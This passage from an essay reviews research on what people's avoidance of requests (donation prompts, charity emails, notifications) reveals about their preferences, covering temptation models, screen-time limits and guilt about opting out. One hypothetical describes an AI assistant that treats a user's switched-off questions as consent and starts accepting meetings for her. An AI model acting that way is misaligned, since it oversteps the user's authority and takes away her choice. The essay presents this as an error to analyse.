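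In this model, a user may stay away because the posts aren't worth the time or because they are too moreish, which makes it better than a learner with a single motive. But consider someone who opens a group chat, reads two messages with interest, and then answers four more because ignoring her friends would be rude. The extra messages take up her time just as compulsive scrolling would, and the model can only attribute them to moreishness.

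Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they would like to spend on a platform and comparing the answer with how long they actually spend. In their model the difference is p/(1 − p), which measures how moreish the content is. The difference would be the same for the woman in the group chat as for a compulsive scroller, and the platform would draw the same conclusion about both unless it also asked her why she stayed.

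They also discuss break reminders, which the model treats as posts with low value and low moreishness. If one post in five in the example above became a reminder with no value and no moreishness, and the user had a 0.9 chance of still wanting more after seeing it, the average visit at p = 0.8 would fall from six posts to about four. Its value would rise from 0 to about 1.6. This would help a compulsive scroller. The woman in the group chat would still have friends waiting for an answer, though the reminder might give her an excuse to leave. Someone like Omar, who stays away because he hates interruptions, would face more of them when he came back.

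Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, try to measure temptation directly, item by item. Each film or video has an enrichment value u, which is what the user gets from it, and a temptation value v, which is its immediate appeal. Users choose the option with the highest choice score,

λu + (1 − λ)v,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much weight the user puts on enrichment. Ratings depend on a similar score with a higher λ, because people probably think more carefully when they rate something than when they pick it. The gap between the two is what allows the system to separate enrichment from temptation. If people keep choosing something and then rate it poorly, the system concludes that it is tempting.

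The system represents each user and item by a short list of numbers, which it adjusts to fit users' ratings and choices. It is penalised when its predicted ratings differ from the real ones, and when it gives a higher choice score to something the user passed over than to what they chose. It also has to account for alternatives to the recommendations, such as studying or sleeping. It estimates how attractive these are from how often people choose them over the recommendations, and Anwar and colleagues suggest that platforms could use short surveys to find out how worthwhile the alternatives are.

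The system then recommends whatever should leave the user most enriched on average, given that they may choose something else. This may not be the most worthwhile item, because the user may not watch it. One of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, on DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. If a student ought to be revising, the best recommendation may be something dull enough that they go back to studying.

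Anwar and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 simulated users choosing among 250 items, with 15 recommendations per round. Over 50 rounds, it gave users more enrichment than recommendations based on clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone. It still did so when it had to estimate everything from past behaviour, whether the platform's items were better or worse for users than the alternatives.

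They also used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings, but it doesn't record which recommended films people passed over. They simulated those choices, assumed that ratings reflect only enrichment, fitted their model to the result, and treated the fitted model as the truth when comparing the systems. Their system again performed best. But in both tests the users behaved as the model assumes, so neither shows that temptation is why real people choose things they later rate poorly.

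Applying the model to Priya shows how it could go wrong. Let refusing have a choice score of 0. Giving then scores 2, because refusing would cost her 2 more. Afterwards she rates the experience at −2. Suppose that λ is 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings, which are the most typical values in the simulations. The system has to solve

0.25u + 0.75v = 2 and 0.75u + 0.25v = −2,

and the solution is u = −4 and v = 4. The system doubles her dislike of giving and invents a strong temptation, because pressure and temptation both make people choose things they later rate poorly. It would rightly stop showing her the request. But it describes items by shared features, so it could also decide that other charities tempt her and hide those, including some she might like.

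The result for Nina depends on what she thinks she is rating. If she rates the donation itself at +1, both equations equal 1, and the system correctly infers u = 1 but also infers a temptation of 1. If she rates the whole experience, including the interruption, at −2, the system infers u = −3.5 and v = 2.5.

The switch that turns off prompts is harder for this system to interpret. The system models users as choosing only among the options on the screen, so it has no step that corresponds to avoiding a request. If the designers counted turning prompts off as passing over the prompt, that would lower the prompt's choice score and look more like dislike than temptation.

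The system also ignores the burden of refusing when it decides what to recommend. It counts enrichment from what people end up choosing, so someone who refuses ten requests and hates it every time appears to have lost nothing. Anwar and colleagues do recognise that showing people tempting things can create desires that are unpleasant to leave unsatisfied. They also suggest letting users choose between a system like theirs and one that maximises engagement, which would at least let someone reject a mistaken theory about them.

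### People who pay for limits

Temptation may still be common. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and users who reached a limit usually couldn't override it immediately.

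Nobody paid the participants to use the limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits until the last weeks of the study. Their use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants gave up $4.20 to have the limits for three more weeks. This is hard to explain unless people expect to do things they would rather not do, and it is what Gul and Pesendorfer's model predicts.

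Participants may still have set limits to please the researchers. Allcott and colleagues note that others have found this kind of effect, along with plain confusion, in studies where people accepted restrictions on themselves. They reply that their participants kept the limits for 12 weeks, whereas the earlier studies looked at a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. Participants who set limits also tended to report more addiction to their phones and more desire to cut down. The researchers found signs of even larger self-control problems when they asked how much participants valued a bonus of $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use. About a quarter said the bonus was worth extra to them as an incentive to cut down.

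These are good answers, and the first is the most convincing, because people who only want to please a researcher would probably tire of being locked out of Instagram. But the surveys walked participants through setting limits to match their ideal screen time, and Allcott and colleagues expect the limits would have had less effect without this guidance.

They estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of the time people spend on these apps, or about 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the direct effect of the limits, because in their model using an app today makes people want to use it more tomorrow. They caution that the study took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, that the participants were volunteers who had responded to online advertisements, and that the estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade.

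The estimate also attributes the limits' whole effect to reduced temptation. People probably spend some of their time on Snapchat or Instagram replying to friends who expect an answer, and a locked app is a good excuse for not replying. Obligation probably isn't the main explanation, since it applies much less to YouTube and web browsers, and participants with limits were less likely to report using their phones mindlessly or for longer than they intended. But the study cannot show how much of the 22 minutes was due to obligation.

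More recent work supports the general picture but adds little. The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy paper on the same experiment, reports that 89% of people with access to the limits used them. This is higher than 78% because it includes people whose limits never restricted them. *The Cost of Captured Attention*, a separate experiment on app design, found that users who could monitor and adjust an app's design features reduced their use more during the study than other groups did. Users with the full set of behavioural design features and no control over them were willing to pay the least for the app. Temptation could explain this, but so could irritation with the features.

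The phone studies also suggest that relying entirely on people to ask for help would be a mistake. Participants without limits underestimated their future use of the apps by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers reminded them of their recent use. The error is small, but it means some people in Tom's position would leave the lock off.

However, the participants who set limits paid to lose access to apps that they could otherwise have opened at any time, with or without a notification. Most people who avoid requests don't do this. Someone who turns off a charity's prompts but can still donate in a few taps has done much less to restrain an urge to give. Temptation is a reasonable first guess about why someone turned off notifications about new videos, because videos offer immediate pleasure, but it is a poor first guess when the request is for money, personal data or a star rating.

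## What goes wrong when avoidance is read only as dislike?

Someone who avoids a request for money, personal data or a star rating may dislike either the thing requested or the interruption, and the two call for different responses. A preference learner that assumes people dislike the thing will withhold it from some who want it, while one that assumes they dislike the interruption may go ahead without asking, even for people who would rather it didn't.

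### Disliking the thing requested

A cause-only learner treats avoidance as a sign that a person places a low value on the cause. The simplest version sets the value of saying yes to the negative of the avoidance price. Priya, Tom, Nina and Omar would each pay $2 to avoid the app's donation prompt, so this learner assigns all four a value of −2.

That happens to be right for Priya and Tom. For Omar, the sign is right but the figure is too low, since his true value is −1. Nina's true value is +1, so the learner gets the sign wrong, as the temptation-only learner did. Hiding the donation option would harm her in the same way.

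Reading avoidance as dislike also makes people's answers hard to explain. Under the logit rule with β = 1, someone who values giving at −2 and doesn't mind refusing would say yes only about 12% of the time, but Priya, Tom and Nina all say yes. Three such people would all say yes only about once in 600 tries. A learner that compared people's answers with their opt-outs would detect that its model was missing something, but one that predicted the two separately would not.

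A fifth user, Gus, shows how wrong this reading can be. If the app didn't ask him for money, he would give $10 through the donate button, which is worth +2 to him. The app asks him for $50, and giving that much is worth −3. He also finds it painful to give less than the app asks for, whether he gives $10 or nothing, and that discomfort is worth −6 to him.

| Gus's response to the $50 request | Value of the gift | Cost of giving less than asked | Total |
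|---|---|---|---|
| Gives $50 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Gives $10 | +2 | 6 | −4 |
| Gives nothing | 0 | 6 | −6 |

Gus gives the $50 and ends up $5 worse off than if the app had left him to use the button. He would therefore pay up to $5 to avoid the prompt, more than any of the other four would, even though he likes the cause and would have supported it unprompted. The cause-only learner sets his value of giving at −5.

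A learner that looks only at Gus's answer makes the opposite mistake. It sees a $50 gift, infers that he would rather give $50 than $10, and may ask for more next time. If the app had asked for $10, he would have given it happily and had no reason to avoid the prompt. Gus is an exaggerated version of the hospital donors who, in DellaVigna and colleagues' model, felt they had to give more than they wanted to.

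### Disliking the interruption

An interruption-only learner assumes that refusing costs nothing and that nobody feels an urge to give. For this learner,

value of being asked = max(g, 0) − n.

Priya says yes when the app asks, so the learner infers that g, the value she places on giving, is at least 0. She would pay $2 to avoid the prompt, so g − n = −2, where n is the cost of the interruption to her. She might value giving at $0 and the interruption at −$2, or giving at $5 and the interruption at −$7. Her choices fit either pair, but in every case the learner concludes that she doesn't mind giving and dislikes prompts.

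| | True value of saying yes | True nuisance cost | Inferred value of saying yes | Inferred nuisance cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | −2 | 0 | 0 or more | 2 or more |
| Tom | −2 | 0 | 0 or more | 2 or more |
| Nina | +1 | 3 | 0 or more | 2 or more |
| Omar | −1 | 2 | 0 or less | 2 |

These ranges include the true values for Nina and Omar. The learner is wrong about Priya and Tom, but its estimates fit everything they do when they see the prompt, so more data of this kind would not reveal the error.

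Priya loses $2 each time the app donates for her without asking. The learner predicts that she will be better off by the whole nuisance cost, because giving on someone's behalf is the natural way to help if they are happy to give and hate interruptions. She would have lost nothing if the prompts had been switched off with no automatic giving. Tom also loses $2 each time, while Nina gains $1.

Automatic giving helps Nina only if she would otherwise forget to use the donate button, which gives her the same benefit. Even if she would forget, giving automatically is better than doing nothing only if the learner is more than two-thirds sure that it is dealing with someone like Nina rather than someone like Priya, because giving automatically would harm Priya twice as much as it would help Nina. Their records are identical, since both say yes and both would pay $2 to avoid the prompt.

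The problem applies to any assistant that replaces questions with inferred consent. Suppose an AI assistant asks a woman whether to accept each meeting her colleagues propose. She says yes forty times, then turns the questions off. The assistant could reasonably conclude that she wants the meetings without the questions, and start accepting them for her. But she may have accepted because her colleagues would see a refusal, and turned off the questions hoping that some invitations would lapse.

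Avoiding a request usually has the same result as refusing it. An assistant that starts treating silence as a yes takes that outcome away, and complaints may not correct the mistake. If cancelling an automatic donation feels like refusing, and Priya dislikes that twice as much as making one donation, then cancelling is worthwhile only if she expects more than two further donations. Otherwise she stays quiet, and the assistant may count her silence as approval.

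### Reminders from a Danish charity

The best argument for prompting people is that they forget, and Damgaard and Gravert built their study of fundraising e-mails around this. In their model, donors who get no message may not think of giving. Someone who unsubscribes avoids future e-mails but also gives up the chance that one will arrive in a month when they feel generous. Everyone in the study had given before to DanChurchAid, a large Danish aid charity.

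In the first experiment, in 2013, 17,391 of these donors received an e-mail asking for money for poor children in Africa. A random half also got a reminder a week later, unless they had already given or unsubscribed. In that half, 0.53% gave (46 people), compared with 0.35% (30 people) in the other half. The reminder half also had more people unsubscribe, 3.67% (318 people) compared with 2.14% (186 people).

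The increase in unsubscribing is statistically clear, but the increase in giving is only marginally significant (p = 0.066) and loses significance once the analysis controls for donors' characteristics. The reminder wasn't unusually irritating, but it gave people a second chance to unsubscribe. If the first e-mail led equal numbers to unsubscribe in both groups, the reminder led about 1.6% of its recipients to do so, fewer than the first e-mail had.

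A cause-only learner would treat the people who left the list as lost supporters. Many were less committed to begin with. Damgaard and Gravert had donation records for most of them, and 1.6% gave in a typical month before the experiment, compared with 2.4% of those who stayed. But some kept giving after they unsubscribed, by text message, bank transfer or other routes. After unsubscribing, leavers gave an average of 3.46 Danish kroner a month, about two-thirds of the 5.15 kroner given by those who stayed. The sample of leavers is small, and the difference between these averages is not statistically significant.

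The second experiment, in 2015, tested whether people leave because of the e-mails they expect to receive. The 43,591 past donors in it received messages that differed in one passage near the end. The control group learned that the charity normally writes about once a month. A second group also learned that the charity would write only once in the next three months. A third learned that an anonymous donor would pay for a child's meal for every subscriber who gave in response to the next e-mail.

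In the control group, 0.49% of people unsubscribed, compared with 0.30% of those promised fewer e-mails and 0.36% of those told about the meals, though the effect of mentioning the meals disappears once the analysis includes controls. Giving was the same in all three groups. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Hidden Costs of Reminders*, Gravert writes that if people had simply stopped caring about the charity, neither message should have kept them on the list.

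This is good evidence against a cause-only reading, but the effect may not have lasted. When the next e-mail went out four weeks later, 90 people who had been promised fewer messages unsubscribed, compared with 70 in the control group. Across both e-mails, 134 people in the promise group and 141 in the control group unsubscribed, so the promise may mainly have delayed their departure.

Anyone who unsubscribed in the second experiment had to choose a reason. The most common was that they no longer wanted to give to the charity, which supports the cause-only reading for those people, although that option was always listed first. Others said they got too many e-mails or disliked the charity asking them directly for money. After the follow-up e-mail, more people objected to being asked than to the number of e-mails. Several wrote comments like "I give when I can, but not when you ask." These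 reasons come only from people who left, but they include all the motives that a single-motive learner would have to choose between.

### What the reminder cost includes

Damgaard and Gravert also estimated what an e-mail costs the person who receives it. They used 54 months of donation records from about 12,500 people to estimate how generosity varies from month to month. They then simulated people deciding whether to unsubscribe, and adjusted the cost of an e-mail until 0.5% of the simulated people unsubscribed, as in the control group. If people plan a year ahead, the estimated cost is 12.95 kroner ($2.35) per e-mail. If they plan further ahead, it levels off at about 14 kroner.

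The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, because it derives everyone's cost from a single unsubscribing rate. One assumption is that the cost is the same for the 99.5% who stayed as for those who left. Another is that nobody remembers to give without an e-mail, although some people who left the list in the first experiment gave afterwards. If people sometimes remember on their own, they give up less by unsubscribing, so a smaller cost would be enough to explain why they left.

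The welfare calculation sets this cost against the pleasure of giving. In an average month, 1.53% of people give, and in the model an e-mail is worth about 723 kroner to each of them. The other 98.47% lose 12.95 kroner each. The average loss is 1.69 kroner per person. The charity gains about 1 kroner per person, after subtracting the future gifts it loses when people unsubscribe.

The average loss is sensitive to small changes, and recipients would break even if 1.76% of people gave instead of 1.53%. The 723 kroner also looks high, since the most common gifts were between 100 and 200 kroner. Damgaard and Gravert's published 2018 version reports that ignoring the hidden costs overstates donors' welfare gain tenfold, which suggests a small gain for them instead of a loss. In both versions, a charity that counted only donations would greatly overestimate how much its reminders benefit the people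 who receive them.

Damgaard and Gravert (2015) wrote in their preregistration of the second experiment in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* that the annoyance cost of an e-mail "can also be understood as a form of social pressure," but a footnote in the 2016 working paper describes the e-mails as a setting with no social pressure costs. In the terms used here, the estimate mixes the refusal cost s (guilt and perceived pressure) with the nuisance cost n (time and attention). The model applies the estimated cost to everyone who receives an e-mail, including people who give. This fits a nuisance cost, since the discomfort of refusing would fall only on people who don't give.

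The mixture matters when the charity decides what to do next. A monthly direct debit would be ideal for a donor who wants to give but finds the e-mails a nuisance, but it would turn an occasional discomfort into a regular loss for a donor who feels guilty about saying no. Damgaard and Gravert suggest letting people choose how often they hear from the charity, or writing to them only when they usually give, such as at Christmas. Either change would help both kinds of donor, so the charity wouldn't need to know which kind it was dealing with.

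### Skips and "not interested" buttons

Recommendation systems rely heavily on indirect signs of dislike because people rarely state it outright. In the data that *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) analyses, 60% of users had reported at most one in every thousand videos they saw. Reporting a video takes several taps, while skipping it takes one swipe. *Benefiting from Negative yet Informative Feedback by Contrasting Opposing Sequential Patterns* (2025) treats a skipped song as a sign of potential dislike and describes the share of songs skipped as a typical measure of how well a music service is doing.

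Skips do help predict what people will do. Models that predict clicks usually learn from a list of things the user has clicked, bought or finished watching. In *Beyond Positive Signals*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the list the same length but replaced some of these entries with items the user had skipped, scrolled past or abandoned early. This improved a standard measure of prediction by 1.9% to 9.6% on three public datasets.

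Even some clicks are better read as dislike. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of a Chinese site for software developers, and 88% agreed that skimming a video or speeding through it suggests a lack of interest. The researchers then changed how a Chinese video platform treated clicks when the user watched for less time than usual, counting them as negative in one test and as weakly positive in another. The share of users who returned the next day rose by 0.67% in one test and 0.36% in the other, although people spent less time watching. The tests lasted only a week but had 80,000 users in each experimental group.

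The dislike reading works well here because a skip is an answer. The video has already interrupted the viewer, who can swipe it away without disappointing anyone. With s = 0 and no urge, people swipe when g is below 0. If refusing is unpleasant, a no is even stronger evidence of dislike, because someone who accepts a refusal penalty of 4 rather than say yes must value saying yes at less than −4. Avoiding the question shows only that the person would rather not face it. A system that gives a dismissed prompt and a disabled prompt the same negative label confuses an answer with an avoided question.

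Even a response such as a skip can mislead a system that infers too much from it. *GISTBench* (2026), a test of how well language models work out users' interests, notes that a skip may reflect a passing mood, too much of the same content, or a video that doesn't suit the moment. Someone who skips several cooking videos but watches other videos about food probably hasn't lost interest in cooking.

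These mistakes can also be permanent. *CoNRec* (2026) observes that current systems typically filter out disliked items for good, so users never get another chance to respond to them. If a system filtered out charities because Nina had turned off donation prompts, it would never record her giving to one, and nothing would correct its inference that she dislikes them.

### Opt-outs and silence

People sometimes switch a feature off because it works too well. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reports that three interviewees had tried turning off personalised recommendations on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app. The study classes this as a sign of overall dissatisfaction, but the three wanted to protect their privacy and to avoid addiction by keeping the app from learning too much about their tastes. Someone worried about addiction probably likes the recommendations a lot, but a cause-only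 learner would infer that they dislike them.

Designers of notification systems usually attribute opt-outs to the interruption. In *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the system that decides when to send notifications for Douyin, a Chinese video app with over a billion users. They attribute people's decisions to switch off notifications to badly timed messages and fatigue. The system is rewarded when a user opens the app and penalized when a user disables notifications. During training, the weight on the penalty varies between 0 and 1 so that the company can adjust the balance later. In a live test, the system increased the number of days people used the app by 0.28% and reduced the rate at which they disabled notifications by 1.9%.

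Fatigue is a sensible guess for why people avoid notifications about videos, and sending fewer or better-timed ones would also help people who feel pressured by them. The design is weaker in how it measures success. Some of the notifications announce new videos from friends, and the system receives the same reward whether a user opens the app out of obligation or because they want to watch. It receives no penalty when a user dislikes the notifications but never finds the setting to turn them off.

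Silence is harder to interpret than an opt-out. According to Gravert's article, if someone ignores reminders from Duolingo, a language-learning app, for five days, the company tells them that the reminders don't seem to be working and that it will stop sending them for now. It then sends far fewer, or waits for the person to return. Duolingo treats the silence only as a sign that its reminders have failed, and the lessons stay available to anyone who still wants to learn.

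Some people want to be reminded. *When Do Reminders Work?* reports a field experiment on medical adherence with more than 4,000 pregnant women in South Africa. Demand for reminders was extremely strong from the start and grew after the women had experienced them. The study's model can explain the results only if people differ in how hard they find remembering or, equivalently, how annoying they find reminders. This is a reason to be wary of assuming that reminders annoy everyone on a mailing list equally.

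People may also ignore a question because it doesn't seem worth answering. *Compass* (2026) describes a tool that adjusts social media feeds and asks users for feedback as they scroll. When the tool could not predict with confidence whether a post matched what a user wanted, users gave usable feedback 33.7% of the time, far more often than when it could. Only eight people used the tool, so the figure is rough. Still, someone who ignores a question with an obvious answer may have no objection to either the post or the question.

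## Does the price people pay to avoid a request measure the harm it does?

A preference learner that allows for pressure, temptation and dislike still has to estimate how much harm a request does. An app might need this estimate to weigh the discomfort of a donation prompt against the money it raises. If someone would pay up to $2 to avoid a request, economists who study avoidance typically conclude that being asked does that person $2 worth of harm. The experiments with the $9 exit and the doorstep flyers can both be read this way. The model of the four app users also builds this in, because it defines the avoidance price as the negative of the value of being asked.

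Treating the price as a measure of the harm assumes that not being asked is worth the same however it comes about. But people who pay to avoid a request may feel uncomfortable about choosing to avoid it.

### Opting out is also a choice

In their working paper *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (2024, revised 2025), Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky argue that opting out of a request can make people feel guilty in much the same way as refusing it. Someone who switches off messages from a children's hospital knows they have done so and may feel guilty, whereas someone the hospital never contacted has no reason to.

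Suppose the app's prompt leaves Priya and Omar each $2 worse off than if it had never appeared. Priya would feel guilty about switching prompts off, and that guilt would be as bad for her as losing $1.50, so she would pay only 50 cents to avoid the prompt. Omar dislikes pop-ups and would feel no guilt about switching them off, so he would pay the full $2. An observer who relied on prices would conclude that the prompt bothers Omar four times as much as Priya, when it harms them equally. People who hate saying no probably also feel worse about opting out, so prices may understate the harm of social pressure more than the harm of interruption.

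There can also be an error in the other direction. A person who could have avoided a request and didn't may enjoy giving less, or feel worse about refusing, than someone who never had a way out. That loss makes the exit look more attractive, so it raises the price. With both effects,

avoidance price = harm of being asked + loss from leaving the exit unused − guilt of opting out.

The price equals the harm only when the loss and the guilt cancel out. If the guilt is large enough, the price falls below zero, and the person won't avoid the request even if doing so is free.

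### Norma's wish

Bernheim and colleagues illustrate the problem with Norma, an example from *Choices, situations, and happiness* by Koszegi and Rabin (2008). Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, so she always splits it equally. But she is selfish at heart, and would love someone to take the decision away from her and give her everything. If a third party offers to do that, she turns the offer down, because accepting would make her responsible too.

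In a formula from an earlier version of the paper by Bernheim and colleagues, Norma gets the value of the outcome minus a penalty for choosing anything less virtuous than the most virtuous option available to her. Suppose she has $10 to divide, values each dollar she keeps at 1, and suffers a penalty of 8 for keeping everything when she could have shared.

| What happens | Value to Norma |
|---|---|
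| She splits the money equally | 5 |
| She keeps it all | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| She lets a third party give her everything | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Someone gives her everything without consulting her | 10 |

Norma would not pay to avoid the decision. Someone would have to pay her $3 to accept the third party's offer, even though the decision leaves her $5 worse off than if nobody had consulted her. An observer who used her avoidance price to measure the harm would conclude that she liked being asked.

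A generous man who values an equal split at 13 and keeping everything at 10, and who feels no guilt about either, would make the same choice as Norma. Her totals of value plus virtue are also 13 for the equal split (5 + 8) and 10 for keeping everything (10 + 0). But if an outsider gave each of them everything, Norma would be delighted and the generous man disappointed.

The formula is a variation on Gul and Pesendorfer's, with virtue in place of temptation. Their diner can choose a vegetarian restaurant in the morning without a struggle, because the hamburger tempts her only when it is on the menu in front of her. Norma can't escape her guilt by deciding early, because it depends on everything she could have chosen at any stage.

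### Why more choices do not help

Choosing an outcome is a different experience from having someone else impose it, so a person's choices don't show which imposed outcome she would prefer. Bernheim and colleagues call this the non-comparability problem.

Proposition 1 of the paper shows that, for a broad family of preferences, the problem can't be solved by watching people choose in several stages, such as a cuisine, then a restaurant, then a dish. In this family, a person's total value is the value of the outcome plus whatever she feels at each stage about picking that option from those available, and she feels nothing at a stage with only one option. For any set of outcome values, some set of feelings then leads to exactly the same choices at every stage.

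Two invented people, Ada and Ben, illustrate the proof. Ada values donating at +1 and feels nothing about the act of choosing. Ben values donating at −2 but feels pride worth 3 from saying yes when he could have said no. Saying yes is worth 1 to each of them and saying no is worth 0, so both say yes.

Suppose the app lets them choose between a setting that always donates and one that never does. Ada chooses to always donate. If Ben had no feelings about settings, he would choose never to donate, and an observer could tell him from Ada. But Ben might feel pride worth 3 when he picks the generous setting, and he then chooses as Ada does. If the app adds a further choice before this one, Ben can feel pride about that choice too.

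The general proof moves the difference between two sets of values into the feelings about the final choice, then works backwards, adjusting the feelings at each earlier stage. What remains depends only on the set of options the person started with, which she didn't choose, so it can't affect anything she does.

Ada and Ben differ only when somebody else decides for them. If an assistant donates for them without asking, Ada is 1 better off and Ben is 2 worse off, and the assistant could not have predicted this from any record of their choices.

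An observer can recover the value people place on outcomes by assuming that their earliest choice involves no feelings. People who interpret avoidance prices usually make this assumption by treating the decision to avoid a request as emotionally neutral. Bernheim and colleagues show that choices can't test it. Data from later stages don't bear on it, and adding an earlier stage requires the same assumption about that stage.

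Koszegi and Rabin (2008) similarly argue that choices alone can never reveal which situations make people better off, even with unlimited data and perfectly rational choosers. Neither result shows that feelings like Norma's are common or strong.

### Comparing a person's choices with a computer's

To find out, Bernheim and colleagues ran an online experiment in 2021 with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Of the 2,800 people who finished, 2,365 were in the main group. Each played seven sharing games with an anonymous partner, such as choosing between $2 each and $4 for themselves and nothing for the partner. Between 32% and 83% chose the more equal split, depending on the amounts.

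The participants also saw the same splits in a version where a computer made the decision and the partner knew that the participant wasn't responsible. About half of them also played opt-out games, in which they could either play a sharing game or leave with a fixed payment of $3, $3.50, $4 or $5 without the partner ever learning that there had been anything to share. Any of these decisions could be the one that determined their pay.

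Participants rated seven feelings about each outcome on a scale from 1 to 5, both for the options they had taken and for those they had turned down. Five of the feelings were fairly specific (guilt, pride, fairness, unfairness and financial satisfaction), and two were broader (happiness and overall satisfaction).

The ratings don't show how much each feeling matters, so Bernheim and colleagues estimated this from people's choices in the sharing games. They used the logit rule, treated each option's value as a weighted sum of its ratings, and found the weights that best predicted the choices. If participants often turn down an option that would make them richer but guiltier, guilt gets a large negative weight.

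Overall satisfaction had the largest effect. People became 39 percentage points more likely to choose the more equal split when their satisfaction rating for it, relative to the other option, rose from the bottom of the scale to the top. The increases for happiness and financial satisfaction were 31 and 28 points. Guilt lowered the probability by 13 points and unfairness by 10, while pride and fairness had almost no separate effect. Guilt still mattered after accounting for happiness and satisfaction, so the researchers conclude that asking people how happy they are is not enough to measure how well off they are.

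To convert this into dollars, they measured how much the weighted sum rose as the computer gave participants more money and their partners nothing. It rose by about 0.46 per dollar. The weight on guilt was −0.85, so going from no guilt to the maximum is equivalent to losing about $1.85, if the person's other feelings stay the same. On this scale, receiving $4 from the computer is worth $4 by definition when the partner gets nothing and no alternative is mentioned.

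### What opting out was worth

Participants were better off with any given split when the computer picked it. The difference averaged $1.03 for the less equal splits and $0.37 for the more equal ones. Some of this difference arose because participants didn't know what other splits had been possible. For the quarter of the main group who saw the options the computer chose from, the differences were $0.76 and $0.17, and the second could be due to chance.

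Quietly opting out was worth $1.15 more to participants than entering the game and openly keeping the same amount, which supports the idea that refusing openly is unpleasant. But opting out was worth less than receiving the same amount from the computer, so quiet avoidance was unpleasant too. Being able to opt out also made sharing less rewarding, lowering the value of the more equal split by $0.42 on average.

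The next table shows estimates, in dollars, of the value of playing three of the sharing games. The opt-out estimate is roughly the payment at which an average participant is equally likely to play or leave, which is how other studies would value the game. The other estimates come from the seven feelings.

| Options (participant, partner) | Estimate from opt-out choices | Estimate from feelings, no exit | Estimate from feelings, exit available |
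|---|---|---|---|
| ($2, $1.50) or ($4, $0) | 3.82 | 3.88 | 3.48 |
| ($2, $2) or ($4, $0) | 4.11 | 5.01 | 4.25 |
| ($2, $2) or ($3.50, $0) | 3.87 | 4.77 | 3.76 |

In the first game, the estimate from opt-out choices is close to the estimate from how people felt when they could not opt out. In the other two games, it is about 90 cents too low, because people's opt-out choices reflect how they feel about a game they could have avoided.

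Compared with simply receiving the selfish amount from the computer, the chance to share made participants 18 cents worse off in the first game and 11 and 37 cents better off in the other two, judging by their opt-out choices. Judging by their feelings, it made them 12 cents worse off in the first game and $1.01 and $1.27 better off in the others. The opt-out prices therefore made the request look worse than it was. These averages include both people who were happy to share and people who felt they had to.

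Guilt about opting out would make prices understate harm, as in Priya's case. In this experiment, the loss from leaving the exit unused was the larger effect in two of the three games. There is no reason to expect the same balance elsewhere.

### How reliable are the feelings?

These estimates depend on what people say about their feelings. If everyone overstates their guilt in the same way, the weights adjust for it, because they come from real choices. But people may think they ought to report guilt about their own selfish choice and see no need to when a computer made the choice. Some of the $1.03 difference would then reflect what people think they should feel.

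The researchers tested whether people adjust their ratings to justify a choice they have just made. A separate group of about 200 rated their feelings before choosing, and neither the ratings nor the weights changed much. The gaps in the table also persisted whether people saw the opt-out games or the sharing games first.

The seven feelings may not cover everything that matters. If they did, people would be equally likely to choose either of two options that they rated identically. But when the researchers allowed for a constant preference, they found that people would choose the less equal split about 57% of the time in such a tie. They call this constant "close to zero" in the main text, but note in the appendix that it is statistically significant. At 0.46 per dollar, it is worth about 60 cents, which is not small compared with a discrepancy of 90 cents.

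The weights should also be the same in every type of game. Six of the seven were, within the margin of error, but financial satisfaction counted for about 60% more in the opt-out games than in the sharing games. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that their model of random error may be too simple for games with three options. They also show that weights from the opt-out games predict choices in the sharing games well. Still, the difference affects the comparison that the argument depends on, because the table's values for playing with an exit are calculated from the sharing-game weights.

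Other researchers have found something like the first result. Berman and Small, at the Wharton School, report that people were happier with a reward when someone imposed it on them than when they chose between it and a donation to charity. Live Science's *How We Enjoy Self-Interest Without Feeling Selfish* describes another experiment, in which students said whether they wanted to keep or donate some bonus money. All of them got what they asked for, but half believed a computer would decide. Students who wanted the cash were happier with it if they thought the computer had chosen.

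The main experiment involved no more than $5 and a partner who was a stranger. In 2025, Bernheim and colleagues also surveyed people about larger matters and about a case modelled on DellaVigna and colleagues' doorstep study. The 496 respondents imagined a fundraiser for a children's hospital coming to their door. They rated how they would feel if they pretended to be out, and if they were at work and only saw the visitor later on a doorbell camera. They would give no money in either case, but six of the seven feelings differed. Among the 184 people who said they would give if they opened the door without expecting the fundraiser, guilt differed by more than 30% of the full scale.

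This is the most direct evidence against treating doorstep avoidance as a price. If hiding feels worse than being out, some residents will open the door to avoid the guilt, which would tend to make the estimated refusal cost of $3.75 too low. But respondents only imagined the visit, and the researchers did not convert their answers into dollars, so the size of the correction is unknown.

Other survey questions show that imposed outcomes can also feel worse. When asked about a higher penalty for withdrawing retirement savings early, 44% of respondents said they would be better off if they chose it for themselves, but only 19% said so if the government imposed it. In the sharing games, by contrast, people felt better when someone else decided. A learner can't correct avoidance prices by adding a standard amount for the feelings involved in choosing, because in some situations the amount would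 need to be subtracted.

### What avoidance prices are still good for

Defenders of avoidance prices can reply that guilt probably fades with distance. Hiding from a fundraiser on the doorstep feels like refusing, but ticking a box on a form months earlier may not. If people feel no guilt about decisions made early enough, the prices they pay then would measure harm correctly. Bernheim and colleagues accept this possibility, provided people understand what they are choosing. If guilt fades only because people lose track of a long series of decisions, an early choice is no better evidence than a late one.

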